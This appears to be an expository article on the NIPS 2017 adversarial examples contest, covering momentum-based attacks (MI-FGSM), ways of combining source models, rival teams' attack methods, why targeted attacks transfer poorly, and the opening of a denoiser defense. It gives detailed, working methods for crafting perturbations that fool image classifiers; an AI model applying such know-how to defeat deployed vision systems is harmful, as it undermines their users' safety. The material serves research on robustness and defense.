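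The team divided each gradient by its L1 norm because the size of the gradient varied a lot between steps. Part of this variation comes from the loss, whose derivative with respect to the true label's logit is the true label's probability minus 1. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.99, that derivative is 0.01 in size. Once the attack has pushed the probability down to 0.01, the derivative is 0.99 in size, about a hundred times larger. Without the division, the early gradients would hardly count in the total. Other norms work too, according to Kurakin and colleagues' contest report.

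### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels with one color value each, the bound is 16, and the attack takes four steps of 4 units with a decay factor of 1. The table lists made-up normalized gradients and their running totals. The normalization makes the absolute values of the two gradients in each row add up to 1.

| Step | Pixel 1: gradient | Pixel 1: running total | Pixel 2: gradient | Pixel 2: running total |
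|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current gradient. It moves pixel 1 up 4, down 4, up 4 and down 4, so pixel 1 ends where it began. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running total, which stays positive, so it moves pixel 1 up by 16. Both methods move pixel 2 up by 16, because its gradient never changes sign.

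The example uses the same gradients for both methods. In a real attack, the two methods produce different images after step 2, so their gradients would differ from then on.

The decay factor determines how easily a new gradient can reverse the direction of the steps. With a decay factor of 0.5, the running totals for pixel 1 are 0.6, 0.1, 0.55 and −0.025. The last total is negative, so the last step goes down, and the pixel ends 8 units above its starting value.

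### Transfer from a single source model

In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all the tested models classified correctly, so the attack caused any errors. The perturbation bound was 16, the iterative attacks took 10 steps, and the decay factor was 1. With Inception v3 as the source model, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of the images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. MI-FGSM still fooled the source model nearly every time, and on most unseen models it more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate.

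*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) repeated the comparison with 5,000 images, a bound of 15 and steps of one unit. For the same pair of models, the success rates were 14.8% for I-FGSM, 23.5% for FGSM and 36.6% for MI-FGSM. All three rates are lower than Dong and colleagues', but the order is the same, and MI-FGSM again succeeded more than twice as often as I-FGSM.

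Momentum helped much less against adversarially trained models when the attacker had only one source model. In the repeat, examples built on Inception v3 fooled the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 on 1.5% of images with I-FGSM, 3.6% with FGSM and 4.7% with MI-FGSM. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the rate for that defense stayed below 16% with every single source model.

Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and transfer from Inception v3 peaked at about 1. Above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones. With a decay factor of 2, for example, the first of ten gradients has 512 times the weight of the last, so later gradients can hardly change the attack's direction.

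The number of steps shows most plainly what momentum changes. As Dong and colleagues went from one step to ten, I-FGSM's transfer gradually declined and MI-FGSM's stayed high. The paper's first version, *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum* (2017), went up to 20 steps. It used the contest's 1,000 development images, a bound of 16 and eight source models together. VGG-16 and DenseNet, two networks of quite different design, were the held-out models. Their error rates, in percent, were:

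| Held-out model and attack | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, I-FGSM | 59.5 | 52.4 | 47.1 | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| VGG-16, MI-FGSM | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| DenseNet, I-FGSM | 63.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| DenseNet, MI-FGSM | 76.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.9 |

FGSM's single step caused error rates of 61.6% on VGG-16 and 56.2% on DenseNet. Extra steps made I-FGSM less effective against both networks and MI-FGSM slightly more effective. MI-FGSM gained most of this benefit by the fourth step, which was useful to contestants, who had five seconds per image.

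### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues argued that different models learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so one model may mislabel small regions near an image that other models label correctly. In their explanation, I-FGSM overfits by ending up in such a region. Keeping a running total of gradients averages out local irregularities in the loss surface and favors directions that persist over a longer distance, which they argued other models are more likely to share.

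As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. But this is partly a result of how the method accumulates gradients. At a decay factor of 1, the tenth running total is the ninth plus one new gradient, so the two must point in similar directions whether or not this helps transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) adds that directions become consistent only after the first few steps, once momentum has built up. That finding fits the explanation, but it also describes only the attack's path and does not test whether a steadier path causes better transfer.

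The team's other explanation was that steady directions give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, or length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and a longer perturbation may do more damage to any model. In the two-pixel example, I-FGSM's steps on one pixel go back and forth and cancel out, so its changes are 0 and 16, with a length of 16. MI-FGSM's changes are 16 and 16, with a length of about 22.6.

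The direction of the perturbation must matter as well as its length. FGSM moves practically every color value by the full bound, so its perturbations are about as long as the bound allows, yet it transfers less well than MI-FGSM, with success rates of 28.2% and 48.8% respectively on Inception v4. The extra length may still account for some of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, but Dong and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

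*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) gives a more theoretical account based on interactions between pixels, meaning how much the effect of changing two pixels together differs from the sum of their separate effects. It derives that momentum perturbations have smaller interactions on average than those of a plain multi-step attack, and it links smaller interactions to better transfer. The derivation is for a simplified attack that averages raw gradients without a sign step, so it applies to TSAIL's method only by analogy.

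One weakness of MI-FGSM as an optimizer is that its step size stays constant, so the image never settles. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the method may not converge even on simple convex problems, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports better transfer when the steps shrink.

### Averaging several source models

An image that fools several models at once is more likely to exploit something they have in common, so the team combined momentum with multiple source models. The attacker has to merge the models into a single loss and can do so in three obvious places. Let $l_k(x)$ be the logits of model $k$, $p_{k,y}$ the probability it assigns to the true label, and $w_k$ its weight, with the weights summing to 1.

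Averaging the logits produces one combined classifier with one loss:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_y$$

Averaging the probabilities, or averaging the finished losses, gives instead

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

These formulas look alike but weight the models very differently. Averaging the losses scales each model's gradient by that model's own error. A model that is already fooled has a large error, so it affects the image far more than a model that is still confidently right, whose error is near zero. Averaging the logits gives a single error for the combined classifier, which scales every model's gradient equally.

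Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted models. In model A, the true label's logit is 2 below the wrong label's, so A already misclassifies the image. In model B, it is 6 above, so the attacker still has to fool B. With averaged losses, the error factor is 0.88 for A and about 0.0025 for B, so A's gradient counts over 350 times as much as B's. With averaged probabilities, it counts about 43 times as much. With averaged logits, the true label leads by 2 on average, so the error factor is 0.12 for both models and their gradients count equally.

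Dong and colleagues tested this on four ordinary ImageNet models, holding out each in turn and building examples on the other three. With MI-FGSM, 10 steps and a bound of 16, the success rates on the held-out model, in percent, were:

| Held-out model | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
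| Inception ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaged logits did best in every row, but the differences are modest and do not always appear on unseen models. The paper's first version compared the three methods using I-FGSM with only three steps and eight source models. On the unseen VGG-16, averaged losses caused slightly more errors than averaged logits, 62.4% to 61.2%. The clear difference was on the source models. Against the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the hardest of the eight, averaged logits caused an error rate of 88.0%, compared with 72.3% for averaged losses. One rival team argued for averaging the losses.

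Having several source models helped at least as much as momentum. With only Inception v3 as the source model, I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of the images, and adding momentum raised this to 48.8%. Averaging the logits of three source models fooled it on 61.0% without momentum and 81.2% with it.

### Held-out adversarially trained models

The more important test for the contest was ensemble adversarial training, the defense the organizers had entered as a baseline. Its makers had warned that it might fail if someone found an iterative attack that transferred well. Dong and colleagues took seven models: the four ordinary ones, two versions of Inception v3 trained against different sets of fixed models (here called ens3 and ens4), and the Inception ResNet v2 that served as the baseline. They held out one of the three defended models at a time and attacked the other six together, with 20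 steps and a bound of 16. These are the success rates in percent:

| Held-out defended model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ens3) | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

MI-FGSM roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rate on all three models. The success rates count only errors on images the models had labeled correctly before the attack, so the attack caused all of them. The results bore out the warning from Tramèr and colleagues within months. In their tests, the most damaging transferred attack had added less than seven percentage points to the error rate of the same Inception ResNet v2.

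The attacker in this experiment had an advantage because two of the six source models had always been through ensemble adversarial training, like the held-out model. This was realistic for the contest, since the weights were public, but the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against an unrelated defense. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* repeated this design at a bound of 15 and again found a clear gain from momentum, though with lower success rates. They were 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8%, compared with 12.9%, 15.1% and 8.8% for I-FGSM.

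### The non-targeted submission

TSAIL did not need to hold out any models for the contest, so its non-targeted program attacked eight at once. These were the seven from the last experiment and an adversarially trained Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made in 2016. The program took a weighted average of their logits, with a weight of 1/7.25 (about 14%) for each of the seven and 0.25/7.25 (about 3%) for the 2016 model. It ran for 10 steps with a decay factor of 1. A batch of 100 images therefore required 8,000 gradient computations, which explains the median running time of 423 seconds.

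The contest report lists ResNet-101 as one of the eight models, but the final version of Dong and colleagues' paper lists ResNet-152 instead, a deeper network of the same design. ResNet-101 is more likely to be right, because the paper's first version, written close to the contest, used it in its own eight-model experiments. The difference should have had little effect on the result.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* gives the submission's official success rates against six of its opponents and sets them beside a repeat of the attack with and without momentum. In percent:

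| Defense | I-FGSM (repeat) | MI-FGSM (repeat) | MI-FGSM (official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 14.0 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| iyswim | 35.6 | 45.7 | 43.2 |
| Anil Thomas | 30.9 | 46.6 | 43.9 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained in 2016 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Inception v3, undefended | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 |

The bottom three were among the attack's source models, so the attack was effectively white-box against them. Momentum made it about a point worse there. It added 10 points against iyswim's random resizing and nearly 16 against Anil Thomas's defense, but less than one against TSAIL's own denoiser. The official figure of 13.6% for the denoiser equals the attack's worst-case score in the final, so TSAIL's denoiser resisted TSAIL's attack better than any other defense did.

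The attack fooled the three best defenses on only 14% to 44% of images but averaged 78.2% across all defenses. Many of the other defenses must have been similar enough to the public models for the attack to work almost as well on them as on the models used to generate its images. Momentum probably still decided first place, since an extra 10 percentage points against just six defenses would have accounted for TSAIL's narrow lead over Sangxia.

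### The targeted submission

TSAIL changed the update rule for targeted attacks. The program divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and it replaced the sign with a rounded value between −2 and 2:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})}{\operatorname{std}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target}))}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\operatorname{round}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

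If four color values have running totals of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2 and 3.7, rounding and clipping turn them into 0, −1, 1 and 2. The program leaves the first value unchanged, moves the next two by one step of size $\alpha$ each, and moves the last by two steps. A sign step would have moved all four by the same amount. According to the contest report, the reason for the change is that five possible moves give the attack a larger search space than two.

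Rounding also explains the new normalization. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 color values, so dividing by the L1 norm would give the entries an average magnitude of about 0.000004, and every entry would round to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a typical entry a magnitude of about 1.

The choice of source models depended on the perturbation bound:

| | Bound below 8 | Bound of 8 or more |
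|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 20 |
| Inception v3 | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 2/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v3 (ens3) | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained in 2016 | – | 1/11 |

In the contest, the two-model version ran only on batches with a bound of 4, about a quarter of the total. The program computed 80 gradients per image with two models and 100 with five, so the two versions needed similar amounts of computation. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain the switch. A plausible reason is that a bound of 4 leaves too little room to push five models toward the same wrong label, so it is better to make sure of fooling the two that defenders were most likely to use.

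This relied on the defenses being familiar, because the team had seen no transfer in its targeted experiments. In *Targeted Adversarial Attack*, the notes to TSAIL's published code, dongyp13 suggests that the large number of classes is the cause. With 1,000 classes, the boundary between any two may differ considerably between models.

Sharma and colleagues note that the winning targeted attack did not transfer, and they mention the contest's limit on computing time. More time would probably not have been enough to make it transfer. In their paper's appendix, Dong and colleagues tried targeted attacks from six source models with a perturbation bound of 48, three times the contest's maximum. MI-FGSM produced the target label more than 99% of the time on the source models. It succeeded 11.4% to 17.6% of the time on held-out ordinary models, about two to three and a half times I-FGSM's rate,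 and less than 1% of the time on held-out adversarially trained models.

Momentum itself may be part of the difficulty. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, argue that a targeted attack must settle near a particular point, whereas a non-targeted attack only has to keep moving away. The gradient shrinks as the target label's probability rises, but normalization scales it back up, so a small, unreliable late gradient counts as much as a large early one. By then the running total is too large for any single gradient to redirect. At a decay factor of 1, the twentieth gradient is one of 20 equal contributions. Li and colleagues call the result "noise curing", and they observed it as very high similarity between successive perturbations in the last steps of a 20-step targeted attack. They averaged over only 10 images, so the evidence is thin. The fault they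 describe mainly affects transfer to unseen models, so it would have done TSAIL little harm in a contest where its targeted program was aimed at models it already had.

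## The other leading attacks

TSAIL's closest rivals scored nearly as well without using momentum. Sangxia Huang, second in both attack tracks, randomly distorted the image before computing each gradient. FatFingers, third in the targeted track, combined its source models differently and stopped attacking those it had already fooled. iwiwi, fourth in the non-targeted track, trained a neural network to produce the perturbation directly. The teams describe their methods in their own chapters of the report by Kurakin and colleagues.

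### Sangxia's random transformations

Huang, who worked at Sony Mobile Communications in Sweden, built on I-FGSM, using several source models. His program took a photograph and a perturbation bound, and used one classifier's prediction, $\hat y$, in place of the true label. If that prediction was wrong, the attack pushed the image away from the wrong label and possibly toward the true one.

A perturbation may work only while every pixel stays exactly where the source model saw it. Another model, or a defense that resizes the image, may then not respond to it. Huang wanted perturbations that were less fragile, so he applied a random projective transformation to the image before passing it to each source model. Such a transformation has eight parameters, $a$ to $h$, and moves the pixel at position $(u,v)$ to

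$$\left(\frac{au+bv+c}{gu+hv+1},\ \frac{du+ev+f}{gu+hv+1}\right)$$

When $g$ and $h$ are zero, the transformation can shift, rotate, stretch and slant the picture. Other values also tilt it, as if seen from an angle. Huang kept the random changes small.

The attack looks for the image within the bound that gives the highest loss on average, over the models and over the random transformations:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[J\big(f_i(T_\theta(x^{adv})),\hat y\big)\Big]$$

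Here $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the source models, $T_\theta$ is the transformation with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over random draws. The exact average is hard to compute, so the program estimated its gradient from a few draws. Each step had three parts:

1. Add a little random noise to the current image, as Tramèr and colleagues had done to get around gradient masking.
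2. For every source model in use at that step, draw a few transformations, compute the gradient through each, and average the results.
3. Average over the models, take the sign, move every color value by that step's size, and clip the image to the bound.

Huang believed no one had previously described, explicitly, the use of random projective transformations in attacks on image classifiers. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* later used random transformations in a stronger attack.

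Huang hand-tuned a fixed schedule for the step sizes and the choice of models. He had noticed that the attack usually fooled undefended networks within three or four steps but took longer to fool adversarially trained ones. Keeping the fooled networks in later steps helped little, so he dropped them, which saved computing time.

Dropping networks during the attack probably helped in another way too. Huang averaged the models' losses, which in a non-targeted attack gives the most influence to models that are already fooled. Once the fooled networks were gone, the resistant ones determined the later steps. But the schedule was the same for every photograph, so the program could drop a network it had not yet fooled on that image.

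Huang tested the non-targeted attack on 18,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had labeled correctly, with a bound of 16. ResNet-101 and Xception, another Google classifier, were also source models, but he gives no success rates for them:

| Model under attack | Role | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Source | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Source | 92.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Source | 92.3 |
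| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | Source | 87.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained in 2016 | Source | 83.7 |
| Inception v4 | Held out | 91.7 |
| Inception v3 (ens3) | Held out | 62.8 |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | Held out | 58.1 |

On the two held-out defended models, MI-FGSM reached 37.6% and 40.3% in the tests by Dong and colleagues, even though their source models included more ensemble adversarially trained networks than Huang's. The comparison favors Huang in one respect, because Dong and colleagues used only images that every model labeled correctly before the attack, whereas Huang required this only of Inception v3. His rates therefore include some mistakes that the other models would have made anyway. Huang's lead of 18 to 25 points is probably too large to come from that alone. The cause of this lead is less certain because Huang did not publish a run without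 the transformations. The number of source models and the schedule may account for part of it.

The attack was weaker against its source models. It succeeded against the two defended ones 87.4% and 83.7% of the time, while TSAIL's attack scored 93.0% and 94.4% against the same two models in the contest, where many of the bounds were smaller than 16. This fits the final standings, in which TSAIL had the higher average but Sangxia had the better worst case. Concentrating on the public models helps an attack against the many defenses that reused them, but trading some of that strength for robustness reduces its losses against an unusual defense.

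### FatFingers and the average of the losses

FatFingers finished only 391 points behind Sangxia in the targeted track, out of a possible 525,000. Its program took a photograph, a target label and a bound, and returned an image meant to make as many classifiers as possible assign that label. The team thought averaging the source models' probabilities, the usual way to combine the models, made the attack unnecessarily hard.

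With $M$ equally weighted models, and $p_k$ as the probability that model $k$ gives the target label, the loss for averaged probabilities is

$$J_{\text{prob}}=-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\Big)$$

FatFingers replaced this with an upper bound from Jensen's inequality, a general result about curves that bend upward. The case of two models needs only school algebra. Since $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$ cannot be negative, $\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\ge\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

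$$-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\ \le\ \frac{-\log p_1-\log p_2}{2}$$

Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of models:

$$J_{\text{prob}}\ \le\ -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log p_k = J_{\text{loss}}$$

An attack that makes the averaged loss small also makes $J_{\text{prob}}$ small, and the two losses are equal when all models give the target label the same probability.

FatFingers' argument was that $J_{\text{prob}}$ couples the models, because all their probabilities sit inside one logarithm. The gradients make the difference plain:

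$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}}=\sum_k\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_k)\qquad\qquad \nabla J_{\text{loss}}=\sum_k\frac{1}{M}\,\nabla(-\log p_k)$$

When an attack averages probabilities, a model's weight depends on how its probability for the target label compares with the other models'. A model that gives the target label almost no probability therefore has almost no influence on the next step, although it is the one the attacker still has to fool. Averaging losses instead gives each of the $M$ models a fixed weight of $1/M$.

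If two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 to the target label, the average probability is about 0.45 and $J_{\text{prob}}$ is 0.80. The average of their separate losses is much higher, at 3.51, because the second model is still far from the target. After including the factor $1-p_k$ from each model's own loss, averaging probabilities gives the first model about 90 times the influence of the second, whereas averaging losses gives the second about ten times the influence of the first.

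Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already encountered a weakness of averaged probabilities in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. When they used them to attack four models at a time, the individual source models gave the target label on 63% to 99% of the images. They noted that the combined loss does not directly push any single model toward the target. FatFingers compared averaged probabilities with averaged losses in its own targeted attacks and found that averaged losses generally did better after the same number of steps.

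This does not necessarily contradict TSAIL's finding that averaging the losses was the worst of three methods and averaging the logits the best, because TSAIL compared them on non-targeted attacks. In those attacks, averaging the losses gives more weight to models that are already fooled. In a targeted attack, the models with large losses are the ones not yet fooled, so averaging the losses can be a good choice for targeted attacks even if it is a poor one for non-targeted attacks.

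The two teams also ran different comparisons. FatFingers compared averaged losses only with averaged probabilities, and TSAIL's evidence for averaged logits comes from non-targeted tests on undefended models. TSAIL also compared averaged losses with averaged probabilities, but the differences were often small. With plain I-FGSM, averaged probabilities beat averaged losses by one to two points on three held-out models and lost by 0.4 points on Inception v3. Neither team published a targeted test of all three methods, so the contest did not establish which is best for targeted attacks.

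Like Huang, FatFingers tried not to waste steps on models that it had already fooled. The team found that the number of steps mattered most and that adversarially trained models needed many more than ordinary ones. It therefore gave each model a switch, $\delta_{tk}$, which is 1 if model $k$ takes part in step $t$ and 0 if it does not:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\delta_{tk}\,\nabla_x J_k(x_t,y_{target})\Big)\Big\}$$

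The program can fix the number of steps for each model in advance or drop a model once its loss is small enough. If there is time for 60 gradients per image, for example, a fixed schedule could give five models 12 steps each. If three of them need only four steps, dropping them early leaves 24 steps for each of the other two. Averaged losses suit this second approach because removing one model doesn't change the others' gradients.

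This saves time, but later steps can undo the perturbation that fooled a model, and with fixed numbers of steps the attack does not return to that model. The design also does not make a model unlike the sources more likely to predict the target label. Its main benefit is that the attack can use more known models within 500 seconds, and FatFingers used nearly all of that time.

### iwiwi's attack network

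iwiwi, whose members were Takuya Akiba, Seiya Tokui and Motoki Abe, did most of its computing before the contest's clock started. Instead of solving a new optimization problem for each photograph, it trained one convolutional network, the attack network, to turn any photograph into an adversarial example. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. If $a_\phi(x)$ is the perturbation that the network outputs with weights $\phi$, and every value of it lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the result is

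$$x^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{[0,255]}\big(x+a_\phi(x)\big)$$

Training repeated these steps:

1. The attack network alters a training image.
2. Existing classifiers, whose weights stay fixed, label the result.
3. The program computes how the classifiers' losses change with each color value of the altered image.
4. It carries this gradient back through the attack network and changes the network's weights so that the losses rise.

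The basic idea came from *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, a 2017 paper by Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer. They treated the size of the change as one more quantity to minimize, whereas iwiwi enforced the fixed limit the contest required. iwiwi writes in *nips17 adversarial attack* that the team also used a much larger network and more computing power. Preferred Networks reports that training ran on 128 graphics processors, with different processors working on different classifiers.

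One of the team's three changes to the basic design was to train against eight classifiers at once, so that the perturbations would not depend on a single model. The eight were ResNet-50, VGG-16, ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, and four adversarially trained models.

It also gave the network a separate output for each whole-number bound from 4 to 16. This let the network adapt the perturbation's pattern to the size allowed, which would not have been possible if it had produced one perturbation and scaled it to each bound. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the 13 outputs contain almost 3.5 million values. The organizers drew only four of the 13 bounds in the final, so nine outputs went unused.

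The last change gave the network a gradient as extra input, along with the photograph. This gradient came from the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the strongest public defense. The attack network could use it as a hint about where that model was sensitive.

iwiwi's program needed only 76 seconds per batch, against more than 420 for the three attacks ranked above it. Preferred Networks puts the difference down to the attack computing only forward, from image to output, with no gradients. This cannot be quite right for the submitted program, because the gradient hint requires a backward pass through the Inception ResNet v2, and iwiwi's instructions for running the attack include downloading that model for this purpose. Still, one hint per image is far less work than the 80 gradients per image in TSAIL's attack. The contest's time limit did not count training, so iwiwi could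 put a great deal of computation into the network's weights and still finish early.

The resulting pictures looked unlike those of other teams. The network flattened fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and added lines that resembled the joints of a jigsaw puzzle. Many classifiers labeled the pictures "jigsaw puzzle", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Preferred Networks stresses that the network was trained only to raise the loss for the true label, not to produce this effect.

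One possible reason for the pattern is that a jigsaw puzzle can show any subject. The network could leave the panda visible and just add signs that it was part of a puzzle, and the same method works on almost every photograph. That makes it well suited to a single network that has to fool eight classifiers on many images.

This reliance on a recurring pattern could also be a weakness. Anyone who downloads the network can produce its adversarial examples with little compute and train a classifier on them, though nobody had the chance to do so during the contest. The network is also harder to change than an attack that recomputes its gradients on new source models.

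### Why targeted attacks did much worse

The best targeted attack scored 40.2%, compared with 78.2% for the best non-targeted one, mainly because an image designed to make one model predict a particular wrong label seldom made a new model predict the same label.

FatFingers tried single-source attacks from ten models on 1,000 images, with ten steps each. The attacks generally produced the target label on their own source model, even an adversarially trained one, but hardly ever on other models.

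Liu and colleagues had found the same thing before the contest. They attacked five networks on 100 images, choosing target labels far in meaning from the true ones. Attacks built on one network always produced the target label on that network, but did so on the others for only 0% to 4% of the images. Attacks built on four networks together produced the target label on the fifth for 11% to 46% of the images. These perturbations were too large for the contest. Their root mean square change was about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, and it cannot exceed 16 when no pixel value may change by more than 16. Non-targeted attacks built on four networks needed a root mean square change of only about 17 to fool the fifth on at least 94% of the images.

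Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that five networks gave as the picture was changed along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. The region in which a network still recognized the fish had much the same boundary for all five. An image outside this region for one network is therefore likely to be outside it for the others, which is enough for a non-targeted attack. Farther from the original photograph, the wrong labels differed between networks.

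They repeated the exercise along the direction of a targeted attack on four networks. The regions with the target label lined up well across those four. The fifth network's region had nearly the same center but was much smaller, and the attack must land inside it to succeed. These maps cover two planes around one photograph, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it. They are consistent with dongyp13's guess that boundaries between particular classes differ from model to model.

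The maps also help explain why one-step attacks rarely produce a chosen target label. No network gave more than 21 different labels on the first plane, and a single step searches only one line. In Dong and colleagues' targeted tests, FGSM produced the target label for at most 0.5% of images, even on the models it was attacking.

Methods that made non-targeted attacks more general could make targeted ones fail. Huang found that random transformations severely reduced the success of his targeted attack, even on the source models. The classifiers usually gave a wrong label but not the target, so he turned the transformations off for the targeted track. toshi-k smoothed each gradient over neighboring pixels, which did not hurt his non-targeted attack but sometimes weakened his targeted one. He thought non-targeted attacks were easy enough to succeed even with such added constraints. A targeted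 attack has to reach a much smaller region within the same bound and the same few seconds. If it must do so for every shifted or tilted copy of the image, it may not find a solution in time.

Another fault, according to Li and colleagues, is that moving an image toward the target class does not necessarily move it away from its true class. The image can gain enough of the target's features to fool the source model and still keep enough of its own for another model to recognize it. A non-targeted attack doesn't have this problem because all it does is move the image away from its true class.

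Results on a commercial system follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues sent their targeted images to Clarifai, an online image-labeling service whose models and training data they did not know. Of the images built using four networks, 76% got labels that had nothing to do with the picture, but only 18% got labels close to the intended target. For images built using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers judged by eye which were close to the target.

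iwiwi's jigsaw puzzles suggest that a specific wrong label can transfer widely if the attacker is free to choose an easy one. The organizers assigned the target labels, so contestants in the targeted track had no such choice. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) treats the choice of target as part of the test and includes a worst-case setting with target classes that rank low among a model's predictions. It warns that the easier settings in common use can give misleading comparisons between attacks. Several members of TSAIL later took up trained networks for this problem. Yang, Dong and colleagues, in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, use a generative network designed for many target classes and report much higher targeted success on unseen ImageNet models than earlier methods achieved.

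## The guided denoiser that won the defense track

TSAIL's winning defense passed each incoming image through a denoiser, a trained network meant to undo the attacker's changes, and then gave the result to an ordinary classifier to label. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and the failed attempt that led to it.

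The winning team began by objecting that adversarial training makes one network learn to recognize objects and resist attacks at the same time, which is harder than learning either task alone. A denoiser only has to learn to resist attacks, and the classifier behind it stays unchanged.

### A denoiser trained on pixels

The team's first denoiser learned to restore the original pixels. If $x$ is the original image and $\hat x$ is what the denoiser makes of the altered one, training minimizes the total pixel difference (the L1 distance) between them:

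$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \|\hat x - x\|_1$$

They call this the pixel guided denoiser, and they tried two network designs for it. A denoising autoencoder shrinks the image through a series of layers into a small summary and rebuilds the image from that, so it loses any detail that does not fit into the summary. A U-net, a design from medical image analysis, also shrinks and enlarges the image, but has lateral connections that carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same resolution.

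The first half of TSAIL's U-net has 14 convolutional layers and halves the resolution four times, reducing an image 299 pixels wide to about 19 positions wide. The second half enlarges the result step by step. At each resolution, it joins the features from the level below with those from the lateral connection and processes them together.

The U-net does not draw a new picture. It predicts the noise $\hat d$ that the attacker added, and the program subtracts the prediction from the altered image:

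$$\hat d = D(x^{adv}), \qquad \hat x = x^{adv} - \hat d$$

Here $D$ is the denoiser. An adversarial photograph differs only slightly from the original, so predicting the correction is easier than reproducing the whole image.

For the tests, the team took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, used a pretrained Inception v3 as the classifier to protect, and built two sets of adversarial examples at bounds of 4 and 16:

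- The oblivious set contains FGSM examples made on Inception v3 itself, and four-step I-FGSM examples made on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet together.
- The transfer set contains examples made by the same two methods on Inception v4, a model that played no part in the denoiser's training.

Both sets were created without taking the denoiser into account. The table below shows the results at a bound of 16. "Pixel error" is the average difference from the original image in the oblivious set, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

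| In front of Inception v3 | Pixel error | Clean images | Oblivious set | Transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0437 | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 48.8 |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |

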